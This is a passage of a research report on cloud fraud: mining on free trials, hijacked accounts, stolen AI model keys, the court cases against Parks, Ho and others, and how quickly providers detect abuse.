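The operators also ran up unpaid bills on some of the accounts, using false details and fake or possibly stolen cards, a tactic Unit 42 calls "play and run". One of the largest unpaid balances Unit 42 found was only $190, though it suspected that there were larger ones. The US prosecution of the miner Charles Parks involved much larger unpaid bills, but a group with 130,000 accounts does not need to run up that much on any one of them.

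### What the miners earned and what the providers lost

Mining on free accounts earns far less than the computing power would cost a paying customer. Morin calculated that miners would need several thousand free GitHub accounts to earn $137, then the price of one unit of the cryptocurrency Monero. A customer would pay about $103,000 for the same machine time. By that estimate, GitHub would give up about $750 of computing power for every dollar the miners made.

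GitHub clearly lost more than the miners earned, but the exact ratio is uncertain. The estimate uses list prices, and GitHub's own cost for a machine is lower than what it charges, especially if the machine would otherwise have been idle. Even if the true cost were only a tenth of the list price, GitHub would lose $75 for each dollar the miners earned. Another Sysdig researcher later gave a lower ratio. Clark (2023), in *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked*, wrote that the PurpleUrchin case had shown a loss of $53 for each dollar of profit, which does not match the figures Sysdig published about that case.

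Waste on this scale does not discourage miners, since they pay for none of it. Morin wondered why anyone would build such an elaborate system for so little money, and suggested that the operators might be practising for more valuable currencies, preparing to take over a small currency's network, or distracting attention from something else. Unit 42's data fit the simpler explanation that the group was mining for the money, since it had more than 40 wallets and had automated the sale of its coins on several exchanges.

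In Clark's own case, an attacker, apparently in Indonesia, took free online courses that came with access to Google Cloud and its AI development platform, Vertex AI. The attacker used each fake account to start dozens of machines in several regions and mine until the free resources ran out. Clark estimated that each machine earned a dollar or two in its lifetime.

Clark says the attacker was seeking GPUs, which mine about six times faster than ordinary processors. But the set-up commands in the article specify machines with six ordinary processors and no GPU, so the attacker may never have obtained AI chips despite choosing an AI platform. If so, the case shows that a fake account could get processor time at Google, but it is weak evidence that such an account could get past the limits on GPUs.

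### The withdrawal of free plans

Many companies responded by cutting back their free services. In November 2020, Travis CI replaced its free service for open-source projects with a limited supply of credits. In February 2021, Microsoft stopped granting free build time to new open-source projects and sent them to GitHub, which it also owns. The Record reported that staff there were investing more in detecting abuse. In June 2021, Docker ended a free build service it had offered for seven years, after what it called a "massive growth" in mining (Docker, 2021).

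GitLab kept its free service but asked non-paying users who joined on or after 17 May 2021 for a payment card, which it verified with a one-dollar hold, as Google does (GitLab, 2021). The company called the measure imperfect and said "We will never fully solve platform abuse", but it expected each new barrier to make abuse more difficult and expensive.

GitLab also listed repairs to how it handled blocked and deleted accounts. It had recently made it possible to stop a user's running jobs when it blocked the user, prevented blocked users' scheduled jobs from starting, and closed gaps that let jobs run from deleted accounts. Before these changes, staff could apparently identify a miner and block the account while the mining program kept running. Neither a count of bans nor a detection lag measured up to the ban would include this extra time.

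Heroku went furthest, announcing in August 2022 that it would end its free plans from 28 November. It said its teams were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse. The cheapest machine would now cost $7 a month, more than the $2.50 a month that one of LayerCI's miners made from each copy. With similar machines and prices, mining there would lose money for anyone who paid the bill, though someone using a stolen card could still profit.

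Ending a free plan prevents abuse but is not a form of detection. Heroku removed the miners on its free plan without having to identify them, so the number who left does not show how many it could have detected. Honest free users lost the plan too, which in effect made each of them a false positive. RedMonk's *The End of Heroku's Free Tier* (2022) describes how much students, teachers and charities had relied on the service. *Travis CI's new pricing plan threw a wrench* describes how the developer Geerling, who had connected more than 200 open-source projects to Travis CI, ran out of credits before seeing the new prices.

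GitLab's card requirement is closer to detection because it keeps the free service open and gives the company card details it can use to link accounts. However, Unit 42's evidence of fake or stolen cards suggests that a determined group can get around the requirement.

The withdrawals are still indirect evidence about detection. If Heroku could have found its miners cheaply and reliably, it would have had less reason to abandon a service that had introduced many developers to the company. Some firms may have lacked the means to detect miners. The chief executive of Okteto, which was also hit in 2021, proposed automatic systems to detect and stop them, but The Record noted that some companies can't spare the resources these systems require.

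Abuse was probably not the only motive for cutting free plans. Even honest free users cost money, and Heroku said in the same announcement that it wanted to concentrate on business customers. Travis CI had changed owners in 2019 and then laid off many of its engineers, according to Geerling. A company that already wants to cut its free plan has an incentive to cite mining as a reason.

Travis CI later said that its changes had brought the abuse "under control", which may well have been true of its own machines. But LayerCI had already found one person mining on four companies' services at once, and a miner like that who lost access to one service would have reason to use the others more.

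### Mining on free accounts since 2023

Mining on free accounts continued after the wave of 2021, the PurpleUrchin operation and most of the withdrawals. The best recent evidence comes from Netlify, a provider that hosts websites and builds them from their code. In December 2024, it described a campaign it had seen between September and November that year. The miners signed up with about 3,200 email addresses, all variations on 46 mailboxes. Most of the sign-ups came from other cloud providers' networks, mainly Microsoft's, so the miners were apparently using machines at one company to open accounts at another.

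Netlify could trace the miners' earnings because their wallets were on public ledgers. Since July 2021, when they were first used, the wallets had received a total of about $6,500 in cryptocurrency at December 2024 prices. Netlify estimated that the computing power cost the affected companies a combined $20,000 to $30,000 or more in each month the campaign was active. One active month therefore cost the companies at least three times as much as the miners earned in more than three years.

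The campaign was far less careful than PurpleUrchin. Reducing the email addresses to their underlying mailboxes would have revealed about 70 sign-ups per mailbox. Netlify linked the accounts in this way, and the activity stopped around 10 November 2024. The company has not published how many of the accounts it had blocked by then, how long they had lasted, or whether the miners gave up or moved elsewhere.

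GitLab's staff handbook also still lists mining on build machines as a category of abuse, and the company's *Instance Resiliency*, last reviewed in April 2025, describes a team that works on preventing it. GitLab sensibly keeps many details of this work confidential to avoid helping abusers, but this also keeps outsiders from judging how well the controls work. Leafcloud, a small cloud company, explains in *Why charge a deposit on a free cloud trial?* that it began charging trial users a deposit because people were opening large numbers of anonymous accounts to mine.

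By 2026, researchers were writing more about stolen accounts than about free ones. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) covers a report by the security company CrowdStrike on the year to June 2026. CrowdStrike recorded a 171% rise in activity by profit-seeking criminals familiar with cloud systems. They still sought mining capacity, along with passwords and access to AI models, but they increasingly got in through accounts that the victims' systems already trusted.

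*Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a different kind of abuse of GitHub's build service, in a campaign that began in September 2026 and used more than 850 compromised GitHub accounts. The attackers run build jobs to copy passwords and keys out of the victims' projects and do not appear to mine. A recent GitHub security control blocked them in public projects, but not in some private ones. By late October about two-thirds of the affected accounts were no longer available, probably because GitHub acted on reports from the researchers' employer, the security company Wiz.

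This doesn't prove that mining on free accounts has become rare, because researchers may have lost interest in a crime that costs each provider a few dollars at a time. But free computing power now has more valuable uses. At Morin's ratio, the $200 of credit that AWS gives a new customer would produce about 27 cents of cryptocurrency. Someone who uses AI output directly, or resells it at a discount, keeps much more of its value. This may help to explain the surge in free-trial abuse that Stripe has measured at AI companies.

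## Court cases and official actions against cloud fraud

The miners on free accounts took too little from each account to interest a prosecutor. Court records mostly cover larger frauds, including two cases in which an individual obtained millions of dollars' worth of computing without paying. Customers who want that much usually exceed the automatic limits on new accounts and have to ask the provider's staff for larger quotas or more time to pay. These cases are therefore evidence of how fraud gets past a provider's staff as well as its software.

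### Charles Parks

Charles Parks, of Omaha, Nebraska, operated two companies, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, in *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), he used the companies and email addresses at their domains to open accounts with two cloud providers under various names from January to August 2021. Prosecutors did not name the providers but placed one in Seattle and the other in Redmond, Washington. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Alleged Cryptojacking Scheme Consumed $3.5 Million of Stolen Computing*, concluded that they were almost certainly AWS and Microsoft.

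Parks wanted GPUs, which providers often withhold from new customers. The indictment, as quoted by BleepingComputer (Toulas, 2024), alleges that he "repeatedly requested" GPU machines from the Seattle company's cloud business and launched "tens of thousands" of them. Both providers granted him higher levels of service and agreed to defer billing, which let him keep running machines while his debt grew.

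He told one provider that he was building a global online training company and wanted "to serve 10,000 students simultaneously". Prosecutors stated in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* that neither the company nor the students existed. They did not specify whether he said this when he asked for more capacity or later, when staff asked what he was doing with it.

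Prosecutors said that the providers questioned Parks about his "questionable data usage" and unpaid balances, and that he deflected the inquiries. He allegedly had five accounts at one provider. According to Reddick's *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*, Parks twice began using a new account there within a day of the provider suspending the previous one for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity". The provider therefore recognised the fraud in at least those accounts but failed to keep him out. Parks may have opened the replacements in advance, since a newly opened account would normally have started with low limits.

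The two providers lost more than $3.5 million of computing power in eight months, or about $440,000 a month. Parks mined just over $970,000 in cryptocurrency, so they lost about $3.60 for each dollar he mined. Morin estimated that free accounts cost GitHub about $750 per dollar mined. Parks probably mined much more per dollar of computing power because he had GPUs and mined Ether, among other currencies, during the 2021 boom. If the $3.5 million reflects list prices, the providers' own costs were lower.

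In a September 2022 video, Parks boasted that he had spent the first ten days of the previous year writing "a really nice crypto script" and had not worked for the rest of the year. He said he had bought a Mercedes by April. If that is true, the fraud was very profitable within four months. He also moved some of the proceeds into CP3O LLC's bank account and used them to secure a $75,000 loan, according to SecurityWeek's *Cryptojacker Arrested, Charged for Defrauding Cloud Providers of $3.5 Million*.

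Authorities arrested Parks on 13 April 2024, about two years and eight months after the scheme ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December, as prosecutors announced in *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case*. In August 2025 a federal judge sentenced him to one year and one day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and the Mercedes. The court postponed its decision on the amount of restitution.

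The prosecutors' announcements do not give the dates when either provider first suspected fraud or suspended accounts, which are important for judging the providers. If the first suspension came in February 2021, one provider knew about the fraud for months and kept serving the same man. If it came in July, most of the losses may have occurred before anyone there realised. Ars Technica also noted that prosecutors had not explained how Parks tricked the providers into granting the concessions, or why the providers failed to detect the scheme.

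The whole scheme lasted eight months, but the lag for each account was probably shorter. If Parks used the five accounts at one provider one after another for equal periods, each lasted about seven weeks. If he ran several at once, some could have lasted much longer.

### Impersonating a wealthy customer

Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean also known as Matthew Ho, had obtained similar concessions more than three years earlier. The Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files* (2024) describes how he acquired the personal data of 70 people, including a co-founder of the video-game company Riot Games, through a criminal forum. Ho took control of the co-founder's online credit card accounts and created an email address in his name. He then persuaded AWS and Google to provide US$5.4 million worth of cloud computing, which he used for mining.

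Ho also tricked providers into approving "heightened account privileges", more processing power and deferred billing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington in *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*. For a short time he was one of AWS's largest users by volume of data. The game developer's financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud. Those payments would have made the account look more trustworthy, because a customer who has paid a bill normally poses less risk than one who has only registered a card.

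Between November 2017 and January 2018, Ho posed as the developer at least 40 times and stalled on payment. AWS suspended the account in January, after repeatedly failing to reach him by email about the money he owed. Singapore police say the mining began in November and US prosecutors say October, so AWS took at most about four months to suspend the account. The police attribute the suspension to the unpaid bill, although usage on that scale would have been visible much sooner. AWS may have noticed the usage and considered it plausible for a game developer.

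AWS supplied US$5.2 million of the computing power and Google supplied US$250,000, according to HostAdvice's *Singaporean Deceived AWS and Google For Cloud Computing Services*. Google may have had stricter limits or stopped Ho sooner, or he may have used it less. The combined loss averaged about $1.1 million a month over the five months of the scheme, two and a half times the monthly loss in the Parks case.

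Ho mined 1,468 Ether and sold 203 of them for almost $350,000. If the rest had the same average value per coin, the companies lost two to three dollars' worth of computing power for each dollar he mined. The range reflects uncertainty about whether the police reported his earnings in US or Singapore dollars.

Singapore police began investigating in March 2019, more than a year after AWS suspended the account, and arrested Ho that September. US prosecutors unsealed a 14-count indictment in October. Ho pleaded guilty in Singapore in March 2022 to 12 charges, six of them for unauthorised access to computer material, and received ten years in prison. His much longer sentence also covered other offences and came from a different legal system, so it is a poor guide to how seriously courts treat cloud fraud.

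### How false businesses get larger limits

A provider can enforce a low starting quota with software, but it has to make exceptions for some customers. A new company may have a good reason to want hundreds of GPUs in its first month. It may also have a recently registered web domain and no payment history, just like a company that exists only to commit fraud. Employees who review its request for a higher quota have to decide whether its stated purpose is believable, often from information that the customer supplied.

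Deferred billing removes another safeguard, the failed card charge. Google Cloud may charge a customer's card when costs reach $100. At his average rate across both providers, Parks used $100 of computing power about every ten minutes. An ordinary card would probably have failed quickly under such frequent charges, alerting the provider to a problem. A provider that has agreed to wait for payment gets no such alert, and it treats an overdue balance as something to discuss with the customer.

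An identity check requiring a government document and a live photograph would probably have stopped Ho from posing as the game developer. Parks could have passed the same check by opening an account in his own name, since he ran registered companies and was lying only about what he wanted the machines for. But a verified identity would have made him much easier to recognise when he came back after a suspension.

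Staff could also have compared Parks's story with what his machines were doing. A training company that serves 10,000 students should receive traffic from many of them. Parks's machines were connecting to mining pools, which Microsoft's investigators treat as a strong sign of abuse in customers' accounts. The questions about his data usage suggest that somebody did notice a mismatch. If so, the provider detected suspicious activity, but staff then accepted his answers or took too long to act on their doubts.

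Staff have reasons to be patient with a customer who spends $440,000 a month. If the business is real, it is extremely valuable to the provider, and cutting it off could put it out of operation. The court records do not show how much this influenced the employees who dealt with Parks or Ho. Toulas suggests stricter identity checks, lower caps for new accounts and better detection of unusual activity. Lower caps would have limited the losses Parks caused only if employees had been less willing to raise them.

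Both frauds also took place before the surge in demand for AI chips that followed the release of ChatGPT. Providers may now examine requests for GPUs more closely because the chips are scarce and expensive. On the other hand, a fraudster today would find it easier to explain a request for thousands of GPUs. Such a request from an unknown company looked strange in 2018, but it is much less unusual now because many startups train or run AI models.

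### Mining on other customers' bills

Parks and Ho left the providers with most of the unpaid bills. In January 2024, Ukrainian police arrested a 29-year-old man in Mykolaiv on suspicion of mining cryptocurrency through hijacked accounts, at the account holders' expense. Europol, the European Union's police agency, believed he had mined more than $2 million worth, according to its statement as republished by IEU Monitoring (2024). Toulas reported that he had used hacked accounts to create a million virtual servers.

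According to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in Ukraine*, the scheme began in 2021, and the cloud provider approached Europol with information about compromised accounts in January 2023, between one and two years later. The provider may have noticed the abuse earlier. It may have dealt with hijacked accounts one at a time and only later realised that one person was behind them, or it may have spent months collecting evidence the police could use.

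The arrest came a year after the provider's report. OCCRP's *Ukrainian Police Arrest Cryptojacking Hacker* (2024) reports that the mining took place over the previous two years, so it may have continued during the police investigation. At Parks's ratio of $3.60 of computing power per dollar mined, $2 million in cryptocurrency would have required about $7 million of computing power. The true figure could be quite different, because the ratio depends on the machines, the currency and its price at the time.

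A much smaller American case shows why this kind of abuse can be hard for a provider to recognise. Joshua Armbrust resigned from Digital River, a Minnesota payments company, in February 2020. From December 2020 to May 2021, he used the company's AWS account to mine Ether, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Minnesota in *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty in “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025). He made just over $7,000 and cost the company more than $45,000.

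His mining added about $7,500 a month to the bill of Digital River, an established business. AWS could easily have taken that for ordinary growth, but Digital River was better placed to know that an employee who had left ten months earlier should not be starting machines. Another AWS customer, the bank Capital One, alerted the FBI to Paige Thompson, who broke into customers' accounts to steal data and computing power, according to the account that the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington gave when a judge sentenced her.

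These cases are weak evidence of how often AWS itself warns customers of intruders. If AWS notices a hijacking on the first day and the customer closes the account, the loss is small and there may never be a prosecution.

### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

Microsoft sued people who had sold access to AI models through its customers' accounts. In late July 2024, it discovered that someone was using customers' Azure OpenAI API keys to generate illicit content, and its investigators found that the keys had been taken from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, resold the access to people overseas, who produced thousands of images that broke Microsoft's and OpenAI's rules, the news site CyberScoop reported.

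The group's customers used the service to make prohibited images, including sexual images of celebrities, which gave Microsoft a clue that cryptocurrency miners do not provide. The lawsuit is therefore better evidence that providers can detect prohibited content than that they can detect unauthorised buyers.

Microsoft filed its complaint in a Virginia court in December 2024, about five months after the discovery. It did not yet know the ten defendants' names or where they lived, so it identified them only by their websites and software. The court issued a restraining order and an injunction that allowed Microsoft to seize a website connected with the group. According to The Record, members began to blame one another after the case became public in January, and some suspected members wrote to Microsoft blaming others.

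The law firm Akin Gump reports in *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* that Microsoft was then able to name four developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. These are allegations in a civil case, in which a company can obtain an order against a website without an arrest. The seizure produced information missing from Microsoft's logs, since an API key identifies the customer who owns it and not the person using it.

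In the amended complaint, Microsoft also alleged that one defendant's relay used what appeared to be stolen keys for Google's cloud. Closing the Azure accounts would not have ended that person's access to other companies' models.

### FUNNULL and rented addresses

On 29 May 2025, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on FUNNULL, a Philippines-based company, and on its Chinese administrator. FUNNULL bought IP addresses (the numbers computers use to reach a machine on the internet) in bulk from major cloud companies and sold them to criminals, who used them to host fraudulent investment websites, according to the security company Silent Push in *U.S. Treasury Sanctions FUNNULL CDN, FBI Issues Advisory Warning*. US victims of these websites reported losses of more than $200 million.

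Criminals have good reason to want addresses at a large cloud provider, because network administrators who block part of a major cloud may also cut off legitimate businesses. They can more easily block an obscure host that serves mostly scams. In January 2025, before the sanctions were announced, the security journalist Brian Krebs described how FUNNULL's customers routed their traffic through American cloud providers (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025).

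FUNNULL presented itself as a legitimate technology company, according to Security Affairs. Hosting companies need many addresses and pass them on to customers, so FUNNULL had a more convincing reason for bulk purchases than Parks had for his GPUs. Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam, quoted by SecurityWeek, blamed the bulk purchases on weak "know your customer" checks in the cloud industry. Such checks would have to cover a reseller's customers as well as the reseller, because even a provider that checked FUNNULL's identity thoroughly would have learned little about the people who ended up using the addresses.

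Some of the activity was visible from outside. The FBI found that between October 2023 and April 2025, hundreds of web domains using FUNNULL's infrastructure changed IP addresses on the same day or at about the same time. The shared timing suggests that one organisation controlled the domains. It may also mean that FUNNULL was replacing addresses it lost when providers closed its accounts, much as the PurpleUrchin group replaced its mining accounts. The moves continued for about three months after Krebs's article, so publicity did not immediately stop the operation.

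FUNNULL needed the providers' IP addresses and reputation more than their processors. Its case is good evidence that a middleman can pass cloud services on to criminals for a long time, but weaker evidence that one could do the same with large amounts of computing power. A customer who rents thousands of GPUs for somebody else uses much more expensive equipment than one who rents addresses.

### Which frauds reach court

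Several of these offenders were careless. Parks used companies that he openly ran and bragged about his earnings on YouTube. Singapore police traced one of Ho's user names to his social media accounts. Armbrust sent the Ether he mined to his own accounts at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and then moved the money to his bank. People who hid their identities better are less likely to appear in court records, even if they stole as much, because prosecutors can charge only people who have been identified.

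Most of the offenders also left someone with a bill. An unpaid balance of several million dollars gives a provider a reason to investigate and a loss to show a prosecutor. A reseller who pays in full leaves no such debt. Microsoft found Storm-2139 without an unpaid bill, but the group had used stolen keys and produced forbidden images, either of which could have drawn attention. None of these cases involves a buyer who paid on time with their own money and used the machines for something that looked ordinary.

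Small losses rarely justify a criminal investigation either, especially when the suspect is abroad. Prosecutors charged Armbrust over a $45,000 loss, perhaps because his former employer could identify him and he lived in the United States. They would have had to connect thousands of accounts, each with little or no unpaid balance, before they could charge the PurpleUrchin group.

Court records also lag behind changes in fraud and in providers' defences. If a scheme ended in April 2026 and the investigation took as long as the one into Parks, the arrest would come around the end of 2028. The large mining frauds that prosecutors have described in most detail are therefore evidence about the controls that AWS, Google and probably Microsoft had between 2017 and 2021. Those companies may have since improved their reviews of large customers in ways the criminal cases would not yet show.

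## Incident data on hijacked accounts and the speed of detection

Prosecutors seldom reveal when a provider first noticed a fraud. Security teams and victims give dates more often, and most of their reports concern hijacked accounts. A hijacked account has a real owner, so a departure from that owner's normal spending shows roughly when the abuse started. These reports are newer than the court cases, and most of the incidents below took place between late 2025 and the summer of 2026.

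### Amazon's mining campaign of late 2025

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a group that got into customers' accounts using stolen credentials with almost full administrative powers. The intruders had miners running within ten minutes of getting in. They first looked up how many machines the victim's quotas allowed, then tried to use all of them, including GPUs. One part of their set-up initially requested 280 machines. They also changed a setting on each machine so that the victim had to reverse the change before deleting the machine.

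AWS noticed the campaign because its engineers saw similar behaviour across several customers' accounts, which no single customer could have seen. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Amazon first detected the campaign on 2 November 2025, the same day AWS says it began, which would make the detection lag less than a day. However, AWS may have dated the campaign from the first attack it noticed, so the true lag could be longer. The attackers' packaged mining program had been on Docker Hub since 29 October, so they could have started mining up to four days earlier.

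AWS says it "quickly alerted customers" but does not say how many it alerted, how long the miners ran or what they cost. An alert does not stop a miner, and AWS treats attacks with valid credentials as the customer's responsibility, so the machines could keep running until the customer's staff read the alert and dealt with the changed setting. The alerts also come from GuardDuty, a monitoring service that customers have to enable. AWS's post promotes GuardDuty and does not show how customers without it fared.

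### From mining to data theft

Google reported in 2021 that intruders had mined cryptocurrency on 86% of the compromised cloud machines it studied. In the second quarter of 2022, intruders used nearly two-thirds of hacked accounts for mining, according to *Google Cloud says it will reimburse customers up to $1 million* (Weiss, 2023). Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) does not list mining among intruders' aims in the second half of 2025. They went after data in 73% of cloud incidents, and in 5% they took over cloud services to support further attacks, for example by sending fraudulent text messages.

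Mining probably hasn't declined anywhere near that much. The 2025 figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and companies usually call in such a firm after a serious breach. A company that finds a miner can often delete it and dispute the bill without outside help. The same report shows how much the choice of cases matters. In Mandiant's cases, which span several cloud providers, intruders got in through software flaws 2% of the time and through identity weaknesses, such as stolen passwords, 83% of the time. Among the incidents Google observed on its own cloud, software flaws accounted for 44.5% and weak or missing credentials for 27.2%.

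Cryptocurrency miners remained active on Google's cloud. Throughout 2025, Google's engineers saw attackers exploit badly configured applications and install programs such as miners in under an hour. Late that year, miners appeared on victims' machines about 48 hours after a serious flaw in a popular web framework became public.

Data thieves can stay hidden far longer than miners, because copying files barely changes the victim's bill. Google Cloud describes one group with links to Iran that kept access to a victim for more than two years, and another with links to China that went undetected for at least 18 months. In 2025, a more disruptive intruder used a developer's stolen token to gain full control of a company's AWS account in less than 72 hours, then copied files and shut down machines the business depended on. The company noticed three days after the first break-in.

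Attackers have since become faster. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a shift from asking chatbots for advice to letting AI agents carry out several stages of an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals using Claude went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud in roughly three hours. The victims differed, so this case is not directly comparable with the 72-hour one, but a company that takes three days to notice an intruder would discover such an attack long after it was over.

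### Theft of keys to AI models

In 2024, Sysdig described a newer way to profit from a hijacked account, which it called LLMjacking. The intruder runs large language models, the kind behind chatbots, at the account owner's expense, and needs only a credential or API key that can call the model.

Sysdig first estimated that LLMjacking could cost a victim $46,000 a day. Six months later its estimate exceeded $100,000, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Sysdig Report Highlights LLMjacking and Other Security Threats*. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* attributes the higher figure to newer, more expensive models such as Claude 3 Opus. These are potential costs for heavy use of a costly model and shouldn't be read as averages. But in the press release for its 2024 annual report, Sysdig also described an actual victim who lost $30,000 in three hours, a rate of $240,000 a day. The number of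 requests from LLMjacking attackers rose tenfold in July 2024.

Stolen AI use is also harder to notice than mining. Mining keeps the victim's own processors busy, which shows up in ordinary monitoring. A thief with a stolen key sends requests to machines that the AI company runs, so the victim's processors do nothing unusual, and the owner has to check the bill or the request logs to find the theft.

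Many of the 2026 cases with the most precise dates involve Google's Gemini models. This is partly because Google has a public forum where victims ask for help, so the pattern doesn't show that Google's customers suffer more theft than other companies' customers. A design problem also contributed. For years, customers had placed keys for services such as Google Maps in public web pages, which one victim told The Register Google had advised, and some of those keys also worked for Gemini. According to a Brazilian victim's post, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, Google required customers to restrict such keys by 19 June 2026, nine days after a thief had run up about $14,000 on a card belonging to the victim's family.

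Thieves can quickly run up large charges on accounts that normally cost little. Three developers in Mexico usually paid $180 a month for AI services. Around 11 February 2026, someone with their API key began using Gemini to produce text and images, and Tom's Hardware put the charges at $82,314 in 48 hours, almost 7,000 times their usual daily rate. In April, the owner of a prototype that had been idle for five months lost about $6,000 in 40 minutes, according to *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*.

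*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), written for the identity company Okta, describes a software architect who opened an AI bill in April and found $25,000 of unauthorised use. Another organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone discovered and contained the fraud. Kirk gives no start date for either case, but spending rates from other cases allow a rough estimate of how long the second lasted. At Sysdig's $100,000 a day, a thief would need ten days to spend $1 million. It would take about 24 days at the rate in the Mexican case and five days at the rate in the prototype case. A large organisation's key might allow much faster spending than any of these, so the real lag could have been a day or two.

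It is unclear whether losses per victim have grown since 2024. The hourly rate of loss shows no clear trend: $10,000 in Sysdig's case, $1,700 in Mexico and $9,000 for the prototype. The largest reported bill is much larger than in 2024, but that could be because more people use AI and more victims come forward. Prices and models have also changed.

Kirk's team also examined data stolen from 5,871 computers infected with programs that copy passwords and keys. Someone had released the data on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The team found thousands of unexpired session tokens, which keep a user logged in, and dozens of API keys that were still valid. A thief with a session token can skip the login page, including any request for a second proof of identity. Multi-factor authentication would have prevented many of the hijackings that Microsoft studied in 2023, but it gives much less protection against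 this kind of theft.

### How long the abuse lasted

The table lists the main cases in rough order of detection lag, with the undated ones at the end. "Not given" means the detail is missing from the source named in that row.

| Case | Abuse began | Noticed | Noticed by | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini key from an idle prototype | 28 April 2026 | Soon after a 40-minute spike | Google, which suspended the project | About $6,000 | Owner's forum post |
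| Gemini key of a Brazilian tyre shop | About 10 June 2026 | About two hours after the attack | Google, by automated alert | About $14,000 | Victim's forum post |
| Mining in AWS customers' accounts | 2 November 2025, possibly earlier | 2 November 2025 | AWS | Not given | AWS |
| Gemini key of three Mexican developers | About 11 February 2026 | After about two days | Not given | $82,314 | Tom's Hardware |
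| Data theft with a developer's token | 2025 | After three days | The customer | Stolen files, destroyed machines | Google Cloud |
| AI key stolen by an extortion group | Between late 2025 and August 2026 | Thief used it for about three weeks | Not given | Not given | Anthropic |
| AI bill of a software architect | Not given | April 2026 | The customer, from the bill | $25,000 | Kirk |
| AI bill of an unnamed organisation | Not given | Not given | Not given | Nearly $1 million | Kirk |
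| Mining in Azure customers' accounts | 2022 or early 2023 | Not given | Not given | More than $300,000 | Microsoft |

In the cases with known dates, someone usually noticed the hijacking within three days. Typical hijackings probably take much longer to detect, because the ones noticed quickly are more likely to be reported. Victims write forum posts about sudden, frightening bills, and AWS has good reason to publicise a campaign it caught early. A thief who adds $50 a month to a company's AI bill would not appear in any of these sources.

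Losses were high even in the case detected fastest. The prototype's owner lost $150 a minute, so a two-hour delay at that rate would have cost $18,000 and a full day $216,000. The owner's budget alert worked, but it only sent a message and did not stop the spending. Charges can also be slow to appear on the billing page. The Brazilian victim's took ten hours, long enough to lose $90,000 at the prototype's rate.

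Card payments sometimes gave a faster warning. Under Google's threshold billing, the prototype's owner received five payment notices of increasing size in one afternoon. In The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*, another customer, Danan, described being charged a further $5,000 within five minutes while looking for the cause of an earlier charge. Danan shut the service down minutes later, by which time the total was $10,138.

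Google's automatic systems stopped the prototype's thief after about 40 minutes, but the thief in Mexico apparently continued for two days. Google may have improved its detection between February and April, after the security firm Truffle Security publicised the problem with old keys. Theft from the prototype may also have been easier to detect because the prototype had no legitimate traffic.

The three-week case is more troubling. The thieves, whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group, used the key to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. AI companies try to detect such attacks from the content of requests, whoever is paying. Anthropic says it disrupted the group but doesn't say whether the key's owner had noticed anything. At $150 a minute, three weeks of use would have cost $4.5 million, so the thieves almost certainly spent far more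 slowly, which may partly explain why they could use the key for so long.

### Microsoft's argument about mining

According to Microsoft's 2023 study, mining in the cloud loses money for anyone who pays for the machines. The best GPU in its comparison mined about seven times as fast as the weakest, which explains why intruders look for GPUs. Even the best did not earn back its rental price. The large frauds that reached court fit this finding. Parks and Ho both mined during or near price booms, yet each used at least two dollars' worth of computing power for every dollar they mined, so an honest customer paying the same prices would have lost at least half of the money.

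If mining doesn't pay, a person who mines on rented machines is almost certainly spending someone else's money, so the provider can treat a mining program as evidence of theft without knowing anything about the customer. AI use has no equivalent sign of theft. Many customers find a model's output worth the full price and use it heavily, so a successful new product can produce the same traffic as a stolen key.

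Microsoft also claimed that providers can detect trial abuse more easily than mining in a real customer's account. Some intruders act through a legitimate user and also transfer the victim's subscription (the part of an Azure account that holds its machines and charges) to another organisation's directory. The victim's administrators then see less of what is happening.

The table gives this second claim only limited support. AWS found mining in hijacked accounts within days at most, and Google suspended a hijacked project within about an hour. The PurpleUrchin group mined on free and unpaid accounts for about three years, but it did so by constantly replacing short-lived accounts. Most of the hijackers in the table mined heavily. Armbrust, who mined modestly on his former employer's AWS account for about half a year, is closer to the kind of hijacker Microsoft had in mind.

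A sudden change in usage seems to matter more for detection than whether the account is a trial or a hijacked one. Microsoft found that intruders have to start machines very quickly to make a profit, and that an unusual pattern "almost always emerges" as a result. In the cases its investigators examined, Microsoft's sign-in system had often flagged the intruders even earlier, by giving high risk scores to logins with stolen credentials. But the system acts on these scores only if the customer has set it to block such logins or demand a second proof of identity. Either setting would often have stopped the intruder before the first machine started.

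Miners need to act quickly, as do thieves who expect the owner to cancel the key soon. Someone who wanted a modest amount of computing power over a long period would have no reason to use up a quota in three hours, and would not trigger most of the signals in Microsoft's study.

### Who pays for stolen computing power

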